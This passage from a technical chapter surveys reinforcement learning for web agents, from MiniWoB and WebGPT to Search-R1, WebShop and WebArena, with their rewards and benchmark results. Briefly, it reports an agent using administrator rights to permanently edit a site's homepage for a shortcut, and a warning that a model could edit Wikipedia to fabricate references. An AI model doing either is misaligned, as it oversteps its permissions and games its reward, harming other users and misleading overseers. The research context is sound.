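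If the agent follows a link that no worker followed, the recording has no response to return, because only the site's own server could have produced the next page. The environment then ends the episode with zero reward. In a decision process, this means the recording supplies the transition function for the part of the site that workers visited, and every action that leaves that part leads to a terminal state. Using a recording makes attempts reproducible, but the agent can get zero reward for a good route that no worker took. Later copies of websites avoid this by running their own server and database.

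On MiniWoB, an agent that acted at random reached 20.8% of human performance. Imitation learning raised this to 24.8%, and adding reinforcement learning afterward raised it to 34.8%. The imitation learning used only about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, or 17 hours in all.

The results depended heavily on the type of interaction. In the task-by-task scores that Humphreys and colleagues later compiled, where 1 means success every time, the 2017 agent averaged 0.42 on the 21 tasks named for clicking and about the same on six tasks named for dragging. Individual scores ranged widely, from 1.00 for closing a dialog box to 0.13 for finding an item in a menu. The agent mostly did worse at typing, scoring 0.00 on entering a password, logging in, copying and pasting, and booking a flight.

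### Exploring when reward is rare

Random clicking does fairly well on MiniWoB because some of the tasks need only one click. It stops working almost as soon as a task gets longer. Suppose the agent can choose among 400 cursor positions and three mouse operations, which makes 1,200 possible actions per step. A task takes four steps, and at each step only one action is right. The probability that a random attempt succeeds is

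$$\left(\frac{1}{1200}\right)^4 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-13},$$

or about one in two trillion. At a thousand attempts per second, the first success would take 66 years on average. A task with one such step would take about a second.

The example slightly understates the agent's odds of success, since a real button covers several cursor positions and some steps can come in any order. But the odds still shrink exponentially with the number of steps. Until its first success, the agent has no reward to learn from, a problem researchers call sparse reward.

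Partial credit doesn't necessarily solve the problem of sparse rewards. On the Alaska Airlines flight form, an agent gets credit for each correct field, but only after filling in all the required ones. The page has more than 200 elements, and a typical attempt needs at least 11 actions. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) puts the probability that a random agent earns any positive reward at less than $10^{-20}$.

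### Workflow-guided exploration

The small gain from imitation in World of Bits suggests that copying a few demonstrations isn't enough. Liu and colleagues instead used demonstrations to produce "workflows", sequences of loosely described actions that narrow down what the agent tries. A workflow for forwarding an email might be to click an email title, click "Forward", type an address into a text box, and click "Send". It doesn't specify which email or which address.

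The method works as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task. For each action, a program lists all the descriptions that fit it in a small, fixed vocabulary. If the person clicked on Bob's email, these include "click an element near the text 'Bob'" and "click any box on the page". Choosing one description for each step gives a workflow, so a single demonstration yields a large number of them.
2. When a new attempt begins, a simple "workflow policy" selects a demonstration $d$ with the same kind of goal. At each step $t$ it samples a description $z$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\psi_{z,t,d})$, where $\psi$ is a number that it learns for each description.
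3. The policy picks at random among the actions on the current page that fit the description. If three actions fit, each has a probability of one third.
4. After the attempt, a version of REINFORCE adjusts the numbers $\psi$, so that descriptions which led to reward become more likely.
5. Successful attempts go into a store called a replay buffer, and a separate neural network learns from them. The network also makes its own attempts and adds its successes to the buffer.

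Suppose a task takes four steps on pages with 50 clickable elements. Random clicking succeeds once in 6.25 million attempts, while a workflow that leaves three candidates at each step succeeds once in 81. The policy still has to find a good workflow. A step such as "near the text 'Bob'" is useless when the next email comes from someone else, and "any box on the page" barely narrows the search.

The workflow policy chooses its descriptions without using the page as input. It has few parameters, so it learns quickly, but it can't adapt when a form's layout changes. It only has to succeed occasionally, because the neural network, which does take the page as input, can learn the rest from those successes.

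Liu and colleagues tested the method on MiniWoB and on new tasks they released as MiniWoB++. The additions include longer tasks, instructions with synonyms, and pages with varying layouts. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the tasks, and the number of steps a perfect agent needs for the longest version of each.

| Task | Steps | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Workflow policy alone | Full method |
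|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick up to 6 checkboxes | 7 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Tick 5 to 12 checkboxes | 13 | 0 | 43 | 84 |
| Tick checkboxes described by synonyms | 7 | 51 | 34 | 94 |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 4 | 5 | 78 | 100 |
| Fill in a form whose layout changes | 4 | 99 | 9 | 100 |
| Carry out a task in an email inbox | 4 | 43 | 3 | 99 |
| Act on every matching social media post | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

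On the inbox task, the workflow policy succeeded in only 3% of attempts, but the neural network reached 99%, which shows how few successes the network needs to learn from. In the last row, the workflow policy almost never succeeded, and neither did the full method.

The imitation-trained agents commonly failed in two ways. They ended the episode too early, for example by pressing "Submit" before ticking all the boxes. Pressing "Submit" is the easiest step to learn because every demonstration ends with it, while the boxes to tick vary. They also got stuck in loops, ticking and unticking the same box. Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to overfitting: the agents had learned details of their few demonstrations that don't carry over to new pages. More demonstrations helped, but on the hard tasks tested, imitation with 1,000 demonstrations still did worse than workflows with 10.

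With one demonstration, Liu and colleagues' agent earned an average reward of 0.97 on a copy of the Alaska Airlines form. The best result in World of Bits was 0.57, with around 80 demonstrations. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage, because its agent clicks directly on page elements and types only text from the instruction, so it has far fewer actions to search than an agent with a mouse and keyboard. Liu and colleagues also left out half of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks because the agent couldn't solve them with those actions. The table is better evidence because both methods trained the same neural network.

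Training on smaller, automatically generated instructions can also make reward less rare. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) describes an agent that trained this way and reached 100% success on several difficult World of Bits tasks without human demonstrations.

### What human-level performance took

Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind went back to the mouse and keyboard and to the original combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. Their main change was to use far more data. They paid 77 people to produce 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks, about 6,300 hours of work and roughly 400 times as much as Shi and colleagues had collected. They trained one network on all the tasks at once, giving equal weight to imitation and reward. Its average score matched that of the human participants. When the researchers cut the data to about six hours, the demonstrations gave no significant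 gain over reinforcement learning alone.

The demonstrations weren't enough by themselves either. In the flight-booking task, which has over 1.9 billion possible variations, the agent trained only by imitation scored 0.00. With both kinds of training it scored 0.87, the same as people did. On the login task, its score rose from 0.00 with imitation alone to 1.00 with both. Compounding error is a likely reason imitation alone failed, since even a simple login takes many small mouse and keyboard actions.

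The "human level" result is an average over small pages with simple, scripted instructions. The environment gave the agent a list of the text strings it might need to type, which removed much of the search. The agent still failed completely on two tasks. In one it had to repeat a sequence of flashing buttons, but it looked at the screen only about twice a second and often missed a flash. In the other it had to find and delete a file by typing Unix commands, and the researchers couldn't explain why it failed.

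### Beginning with a language model

A year later, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, got comparable results without training on the tasks. They gave OpenAI's chat models the page's HTML and two or three demonstrations in the prompt, whereas the DeepMind agent had used about 23,000 demonstrations per task. The language model first wrote a plan, criticized it and revised it. It then adapted each action to the current page and to the format the software accepted.

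Across 55 MiniWoB++ tasks, this agent came second to the DeepMind agent but beat a version of that agent without the list of text strings. It was weak at tic-tac-toe and other tasks that call for thinking ahead. But Kim and colleagues could use the file-deletion task as a worked example, in which the model plans the Unix commands. Such commands appear in a language model's training text, so the model doesn't have to discover them by pressing keys.

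Pretraining therefore makes exploration much easier. A language model given an email page and the instruction "forward this to Alice" already assigns a high probability to clicking "Forward". If the model picks the right action 60% of the time at each step of the four-step task, it completes the task in 13% of attempts. A GRPO group of eight attempts then has a 67% chance of containing at least one success and will almost certainly contain failures to compare with it, so training can start on the first day instead of after 66 years.

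The starting point has to be good enough, however. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on MiniWoB++ and on WorkArena, a harder set of office tasks. For imitation they used successful attempts by a model with 70 billion parameters. These are the success rates in percent on new versions of the training tasks:

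| | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | 29.5 | 43.5 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
| WorkArena | 8.3 | 8.0 | 28.4 | 35.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone helped the model that already solved nearly a third of its tasks, but not the one that solved a twelfth. The starting success rate may not fully explain this difference, because WorkArena also has longer tasks. On types of WorkArena task that were absent from training, reinforcement learning alone did raise the success rate slightly, from 4.2% to 11.5%. Even with both methods, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained completely unsolved. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the larger model and the rarity of reward.

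Exploration can also lead an agent to succeed in unintended ways. In one WorkArena task, the agent was supposed to order hardware through a catalogue. It had administrator rights, and it learned to edit its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. The change persisted after the episode, so other agents later started from an altered site and failed for reasons unrelated to their own policies.

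*From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026) also starts with imitation. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), starting this way gave an advantage of about ten percentage points that lasted throughout reinforcement learning.

### From World of Bits to ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a visual browser, read web pages as text and run code. Casey Chu, a member of the team, traced it back to 2017 in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. The code name for the part that uses a computer was "World of Bits 2". Its training also sounds similar to training in World of Bits. The model tries hard tasks with the tools it has and earns reward for completing them correctly and efficiently.

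When asked what had changed, Chu pointed to scale and guessed that computing power and training data had grown by a factor of about 100,000. Chu also said that the model must be able to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning starts, and that getting it to that point had taken two or three years. Andrej Karpathy, who helped create World of Bits, gave Patel a similar explanation in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Karpathy called the original project "way too early" because an agent that stumbles around with a mouse and keyboard gets too little reward to learn from, and he thinks the language model has to come first.

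These are recollections rather than experiments, and DeepMind's agent complicates them because it reached human level on MiniWoB without a pretrained language model. But it needed thousands of hours of demonstrations for pages much simpler than real websites, and nobody had shown that it could learn a new task from a few examples. Karpathy's explanation seems right for an agent that has to work on any website.

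MiniWoB includes a task that requires picking a date from a calendar, and the 2017 agent scored 0.00 on it. In the Sequoia interview, Isa Fulford, another member of the team, said that picking a date was still the hardest task for ChatGPT agent.

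## WebGPT and later research agents: browsing in order to answer

In 2021, between World of Bits and ChatGPT agent, OpenAI trained a language model, WebGPT, to look things up on the web and write a paragraph-length answer with references. This was a narrower use of browsing, and the model never had to log in or pick a date. Its policy was OpenAI's pretrained language model GPT-3, in sizes from 760 million to 175 billion parameters.

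*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) took most of its questions from ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One question was why certain words are "bad" and don't belong in social settings. No checker can grade an answer to a question like that by comparing it with a number.

### A browser made of text

WebGPT used a text-only browser, with no screen images or mouse. Software fetched each page, converted it to plain text and numbered the links, and the model responded with one command at a time.

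| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Click, with a link number | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| Scroll up or down, by 1 to 3 steps | Moves through the page |
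| Top | Returns to the start of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End, with "Answer" | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End, with "Nonsense" or "Controversial" | Stops without an answer |

Any other text used up an action and did nothing.

At each step, the model received a fresh prompt containing the question, a summary of its past actions, and the title and visible text of the current page. It had no other memory of the episode, so it lost any useful sentence that it read but did not quote before moving on.

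Browsing stopped when the model gave an End command, reached the limit on actions (100 in the main tests) or used up the space allotted for quotes. The software then showed the model the question and the quotes it had collected, and the model wrote its answer using only those. If it had collected no quotes, the episode ended without an answer.

The software also removed Reddit and Quora from the search results and hid any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer. Without these filters, the model could have found the original Reddit thread and copied from it.

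### A reward learned from comparisons

Training started with imitation because GPT-3 could not yet use the browser's commands. Contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the same browser and produced 6,209 demonstrations, each taking about 15 minutes. Supervised fine-tuning on these taught the model to browse, but imitation doesn't directly reward good answers.

For that, Nakano and colleagues needed a score. They showed people two answers to the same question, each with its references, and asked which was better. They collected 21,548 such comparisons, which took about ten minutes each, and used around 16,000 of them to train a reward model. This is a second language model that reads a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with its references and returns a number $r(x, y)$. The numbers are meant to predict people's choices:

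$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B))}}.$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

$$-\big[\,p \log P + (1 - p)\log(1 - P)\,\big],$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie. With the one-point lead, the loss is 0.31 if the person did choose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores further. Only differences between scores matter.

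Human judgments are a noisy source of data for such a model. Two contractors judging the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time. They had to check whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, but they did not have to research whether the claim was true. This made the work feasible, but Nakano and colleagues warn that it encourages a model to pick references that look convincing. In one test, on a question unlike the usual ones, WebGPT quoted an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

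### What reinforcement learning added

The researchers used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, starting from the imitation-trained model. The reward for an episode was

$$r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token } t)}{\pi_{\text{imitation}}(\text{token } t)},$$

with $\beta = 0.02$ and the sum running over the tokens the model wrote while browsing and answering. The second term penalizes drift, as in GRPO, because a reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that trains against it for too long finds answers that score well and that people don't like. The discount factor was 1, so a long search cost nothing in itself.

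The other way, best-of-n, required no further training. The model answered each question 4, 16 or 64 times, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring answer.

Best-of-n improved answers more than reinforcement learning did. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the large imitation-trained model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the model after reinforcement learning to that same baseline 58% of the time. By the formula above, those rates correspond to gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Combining the two methods was hardly better than using best-of-n alone.

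Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why choosing the best of 64 attempts worked better than reinforcement learning. Sixty-four attempts use far more computation and visit many more websites, and the choice among them is made after the browsing is done. The reward model had mostly seen answers from imitation and best-of-n, so reinforcement learning could more easily exploit its mistakes. Reinforcement learning also made the model's attempts less varied. But its 58% came from one attempt per question, so reinforcement learning is useful when there isn't enough computing power for 64.

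The best-known results of WebGPT therefore come from a system without reinforcement learning. The 175-billion-parameter model, trained by imitation and using best-of-64 sampling, beat the answers of its own human demonstrators 56% of the time and the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The first figure is more informative because the Reddit comparison used different judges with minimal instructions, and Reddit users write in a different style and for a different purpose. A rate above 50% against the demonstrators is more than one would expect from copying them, so the human comparisons probably contributed something that the demonstrations lacked.

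### Between the two settings

A WebGPT episode differs from both writing a single answer and completing a task like booking a flight. Its state can be written as a pair, $s_t = (w, b_t)$, where $w$ is the content of the web and $b_t$ is the condition of the browser, including the current page and the saved quotes. The model's commands change only $b_t$, whereas selecting a fare or pressing "Pay" in the flight task also changes $w$.

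Nakano and colleagues restricted WebGPT to sending queries to Bing and following existing links. They point out that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model happened to try it.

Best-of-64 depends on the same property. The system can attempt a question 64 times, keep one draft and discard the other 63 without harm, but 64 attempts at the flight task could leave the traveller with many tickets.

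The scoring also resembles that of single-turn text generation. The reward model takes only the final text and its references as input, so it gives the same score to two attempts that end with the same quotes and answer, even if one took ten actions and the other ninety. Writing the answer is itself a single-turn problem, with the question and quotes as the prompt. Nakano and colleagues used this in training by having the model write 15 more answers from the same quotes after each browsing episode, which roughly doubled sample efficiency.

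WebGPT's browsing doesn't fit the single-turn setting, because the quotes come from pages the model chose to open, and a second query can depend on what the first one found. Zhang and colleagues define actions on an environment broadly enough to include browsing, since an action may modify the environment's state or only acquire new information. Almost all of WebGPT's commands only acquire information.

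### Search-R1

By 2025, models could learn to search without demonstrations or a learned reward. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the simplest method, which uses questions with short known answers so that a program can score the model's answers.

In each attempt, the model receives instructions that allow it to search and explain how to mark a query. When the model finishes a query, the software pauses it, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the text. The model can then search again or give a marked final answer, up to a limit on the number of actions. If it does neither, the software inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and lets it try again. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The training update excludes the retrieved text.

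This environment is simpler than WebGPT's, with no links to click and a copy of Wikipedia that never changes, but it allows a clean comparison between answering from memory and answering with search. The table shows the share of exact matches for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven question sets.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Answer directly, no training | 18.1% |
| Imitation | 20.7% |
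| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One automatic search before answering, no training | 30.4% |
| Search-R1, with PPO | 43.1% |

Reinforcement learning without search can improve how the model uses the information it already has, but it can't supply a missing fact. A single automatic search supplies facts, but only those that the original question retrieves. Search-R1 lets the model read the first results and then choose what to search for next.

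During training, the responses got shorter for the first 100 steps as the model dropped filler. They then grew longer as the model learned to search more often, although no part of the reward was for searching.

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several linked facts, being able to search repeatedly helped the larger model but barely helped the smaller one. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 19.6%, compared with 5.8% with one automatic search. The base version with 3 billion parameters reached 4.9%, compared with 4.7% with one automatic search.

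*ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also trains a model to search without demonstrations of the reasoning, using GRPO. WebGPT needed demonstrations because GPT-3 couldn't use its browser at all. By 2025, models could follow written instructions for marking a query, so they sometimes succeeded from the start.

### An open research agent

Commercial research agents take this much further and may work on one question for tens of minutes before producing a report. Most are closed, including OpenAI's deep research. OpenAI has given only the brief outline of training described earlier for the related ChatGPT agent.

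Alibaba has published much more about its own system. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active for each token. The model can search the web and Google Scholar, visit pages, run Python code and read files. As in Search-R1, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and most of the effort went into other parts of the system.

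Before reinforcement learning, the model learns by imitation in two stages. The first continues its pretraining on a large amount of synthetic agent behaviour, such as plans, reasoning over search results and choices between possible actions. The second trains it on complete attempts by other open models, filtered for quality. The questions are also synthetic. Software builds a network of linked facts from the web, generates a question from part of it, and makes the question harder by making vague the details that would give the answer away.

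The developers tested their training methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia, then trained the final model on the live web, where an outage can look like a bad decision by the agent. Their software therefore stores results, retries failed requests and switches to a backup search service when needed. The developers conclude that stable environments and good data matter more than the choice of algorithm.

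The algorithm is a modified version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Before training, the developers removed questions that the model always or never solved, since these provide no training signal, and they added harder ones as the model improved. They also excluded some failed attempts from the update, such as those that reached the length limit before giving an answer, because learning from every failure had made training unstable and could lead to collapse.

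For long searches, the model can keep a running report. At each turn it receives the question, its report so far, and its last action with the result, then rewrites the report and chooses the next action. WebGPT's prompt was also a summary, but software assembled it from fixed parts. Letting the model write its own notes is more flexible, but the model can drop a fact it still needs, as in the shopping task.

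### BrowseComp

The usual test for these agents is BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check once found. When Alibaba ran its tests in September 2025, Tongyi DeepResearch answered 43.4% correctly, against a reported 51.5% for OpenAI's deep research. A "heavy mode", in which several copies worked in parallel and another model combined their reports, raised Tongyi's score to 58.3%. Like best-of-64, this mode uses more computation to make extra attempts, and both methods work because the attempts don't interfere with one another.

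A year later the best scores on the benchmark were above 90%. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In late October 2026, Steel.dev, which collects published results, ranked a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents first, at 92.2%. Its notes also mention a higher score, 93.3%, for a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5, which gets 88.0% when it works alone. Small models have also improved. AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reached 84.0%, nearly twice the score of the similarly sized Tongyi model, although AREX-2 was allowed up to 1,500 turns and Tongyi only 128 tool calls.

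These scores measure whole systems, including the software around the model. One open Qwen model got 78.6% or 69.0% depending on how the software managed its history. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, ran its own tests in August 2026 with different search providers and search limits. Its best result was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 turns of search, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. With that much uncertainty, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

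### Does a question with searches count as multi-turn?

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers use the term "multi-turn" too loosely. They write that some researchers apply it to "tool-augmented single queries." Wang and Ammanabrolu consider this a "pseudo-multi-turn" adaptation of single-turn methods and think it has made results from different papers impossible to compare.

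Their own experiments use text adventures, simulated households and software repairs. In one adventure, the agent has to take a keycard from a case, use it to unlock a chest, open the chest and take out a calendar. Each action changes what the next one can do. An agent without the keycard can't open the chest, however well it phrases the command. In a search task, by contrast, every query is available from the start, and a bad one wastes a turn but leaves the others available.

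The paper they cite as an example is an earlier version of *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Wei and colleagues see their work quite differently. They describe a search task as a decision process in which each step is a turn and the state is the history. They consider training with a single final reward "single-turn" because it treats the whole attempt as one decision. By that standard, Search-R1 is single-turn however many searches it makes.

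In their experiment with GRPO, the agent searched once and then answered, so each attempt had two turns. With a reward only for the final answer, the model ended up with no correct answers. Adding rewards for a working search and for finding the answer in the results, all combined into one total, raised accuracy to 33%. Giving each turn its own advantage raised it to 50%. How the reward treats turns can therefore matter even when there are only two. But Search-R1 learned from final answers alone, also with GRPO and a model of the same size, so the complete failure was not inevitable.

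The method with separate advantages also shows why critics worry about such short tasks, since the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. It compares $G$ alternative actions at every turn before the last, which takes $G^{K-1}$ attempts for $K$ turns. With $G = 8$, a two-turn task needs 8 attempts, while the seven turns of the flight task would need 262,144. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also test versions of PPO that don't have it.

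Findings from search may not carry over to other tasks. In Search-R1, PPO and GRPO ended with similar training rewards. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's simplest text adventure, PPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15% to 88%, while GRPO raised it only to 18%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO reached 98% and GRPO 79%. The models and settings differ too much for this to be a direct test, but it is a reason not to choose an algorithm for a booking agent based on results from search tasks.

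The number of turns doesn't separate the two camps. Those simple adventures can be solved in four steps, while WebGPT could take 100 actions and Tongyi 128. Search also fits the formal definition. To answer where the director of a certain film was born, the agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the birthplace. The observation between those two decisions changes the second, which is all that a horizon greater than one requires.

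Search tasks are therefore multi-turn, and Wang and Ammanabrolu's label is too strong. Their underlying complaint is still sound, because a task can be multi-turn without its actions having lasting effects. An agent that has learned only to search has never had to deal with booking the wrong seat or making a payment it can't reverse.

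## WebShop and WebArena: computing the reward from what the agent did

A program can score a search agent by comparing its answer with a reference. When an agent buys shoes or posts a question on a forum, the program can instead check the resulting order or new page. The WebShop and WebArena environments compute rewards from such results. WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the shopper's requirements, while WebArena scores each attempt as either a success or a failure.

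### The simulated shop

In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a shop from 1.18 million products copied from Amazon's website. They also collected 12,087 shopping instructions, each written by a crowdworker who saw a target product and described what to buy without giving its full title.

The shop has search pages, results pages, product pages and pages with further details about a product. On a search page, the agent can only submit a query, which it writes itself. On every other page, it can only choose a button, such as a product's title, "Size 9", "Back to search" or "Buy". Choosing "Buy" ends the episode. The search engine always returns the same products for the same query, so every transition is deterministic.

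The environment also stores information that the agent never sees. Yao and colleagues labelled the products with short attributes such as "waterproof", drawn from 670 phrases they extracted from product titles and descriptions. The agent has to infer these attributes from the page, but the reward program can look them up.

When the agent buys a product, its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + m_{\text{price}}}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}.$$

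The instruction asks for $n_{\text{att}}$ attributes and $n_{\text{opt}}$ options, such as a colour or size, and the purchase matches $m_{\text{att}}$ and $m_{\text{opt}}$ of them. The price term $m_{\text{price}}$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the total number of requirements, including the price limit, so the fraction is the share that the purchase meets.

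One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. Suppose the agent finds a suitable pair but buys it in grey:

| Requirement | Purchase | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute: waterproof | Waterproof | 1 |
| Attribute: soft sole | Soft sole | 1 |
| Option: black and blue | Grey | 0 |
| Price: under $90 | $75 | 1 |

The product is the right type, so $r_{\text{type}} = 1$ and the reward is $3/4 = 0.75$. The type factor prevents high scores for the wrong kind of product. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, may both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and available in packs of two. The factor drops to 0.1 or 0 when the product titles have little or nothing in common.

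Any purchase that meets every requirement earns a reward of 1, even if it isn't the target product. But the formula weights all requirements equally, so buying shoes in the wrong size, which the shopper can't wear, loses no more reward than buying them in the wrong colour. *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, by Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, lists the reward's faithfulness to human evaluation among WebShop's shortcomings.

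### A higher score without more perfect purchases

Yao and colleagues used one pretrained language model to write search queries and another to choose buttons. They trained both to imitate about 1,000 human shopping sessions, then trained the button-choosing model further with a policy gradient. The table shows the results on 500 new instructions. The score is the average reward multiplied by 100, and full success means a reward of 1.

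| | Average score | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the instruction text, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Expert human shoppers | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score but not the rate of full success. That rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, or two purchases in 500, so it is best read as unchanged. Without imitation learning first, reinforcement learning did worse than buying the first search result.

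The agent had learned to visit fewer pages, an average of 4.8 per attempt instead of 9.4, and it looked at fewer products. Its scores for product type, attributes and price went up, but its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. Human experts visited 11.3 pages on average and scored 73.9 for options. In one task, which called for a hand-painted pillow cover in a particular size and pattern, the agent searched, opened a product and bought it without selecting any options, for a reward of 0.25. The human shopper took 17 actions and received a reward of 1.

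Poor search queries explain little of the gap. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that could see the hidden attributes and try every product and option in the search results. It reached 85.4% full success even when it used the instruction text as its only query.

The researchers then tested their agents on the real Amazon and eBay websites, using 100 instructions and no further training, and scored the purchases by hand. On Amazon, the agent trained with reinforcement learning scored 65.9, compared with 61.5 for imitation alone, but it fully succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 27%. On eBay, it also scored about four points higher, while both agents fully succeeded 21% of the time. These samples are small, but the pattern matches the one in the simulated shop.

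### WebArena's sites and checkers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* to be closer to the real web. It hosts working versions of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the software-development site GitLab and a shop administration system. The agent can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. The sites run on open-source software and contain data from their real counterparts.

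The agent sees the page's URL, the open tabs and the current page. The page can come as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a shorter version of the DOM that gives each element's role, text and properties. The agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs and open URLs.

WebArena has 812 tasks, based on 241 templates. One template, for example, asks for an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and the site names can change. The checker for a task may inspect the agent's answer, a page or a site's database:

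| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is exactly "Samantha Jones" |
| Find the name and email address for a phone number | The answer contains both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Compare walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 judges the answer equivalent to the reference |
| Open the merge requests assigned to the user | The agent is at the right GitLab address |
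| Ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in NYC | The new post is in the right place and contains the right words |

For the last task, the agent has to find the forum's New York section, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it. The checker then works through these steps:

1. It finds the address of the latest post.
2. It tests whether the address contains "/f/nyc", the New York section.
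3. It opens the post and extracts the text with a line of JavaScript.
4. It tests whether the text contains "a car in NYC".

The reward is 1 if both tests pass and 0 otherwise. The agent can reach the form by any route, which is an advantage over comparing its actions with a demonstration. But the test for specific words is crude, since it rejects "Do I need a car in New York City?" and accepts "Selling a car in NYC".

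Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent should answer that they can't be done. That answer is hard to reward well, because an agent that gives up too early can give the same one as an agent that has searched thoroughly. When the instructions mentioned that some tasks were impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible ones.

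Without that hint, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of all tasks, the best result in 2023. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. In October 2026, OpAgent from CodeFuse AI had the highest score in Steel.dev's *Web navigation benchmark*, at 71.6%. According to Steel.dev, OpAgent uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro for planning and a separately trained model to locate elements on the page.

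Published WebArena scores don't all come from the same test. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an evaluation that can include a majority vote of five judge models. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 tasks because the Wikipedia copy needed for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded.

### One interface for many environments

WebShop and WebArena use different commands and present pages differently, so an agent built for one can't run on the other without changes. BrowserGym, an open-source library from ServiceNow, removes much of the work of adapting agents between MiniWoB, WebArena, WorkArena and several other environments. It gives them all the same "reset" and "step" operations and shared formats for pages and actions.

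ServiceNow (2024) gives an example of such actions in a task that asks for the name "Enola" in a text field. The model responds with `fill('14', 'Enola')` and `click('15')`, where the numbers identify the field and the button. The same commands can fill in and submit a forum post, but each environment keeps its own tasks and checkers. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* that a shared interface makes runs more consistent but doesn't guarantee that every final judgment is correct.

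### Partial and all-or-nothing reward

Partial and all-or-nothing rewards reinforce different attempts. Suppose four attempts at the sneaker task meet four, three, three and none of the requirements. The table shows each attempt's reward and GRPO advantage under both schemes.

| Requirements met | Partial reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.73 |
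| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 | −1.67 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training with partial reward makes the two near misses more likely. All-or-nothing reward gives them the same score as the useless purchase, so training makes all three less likely.

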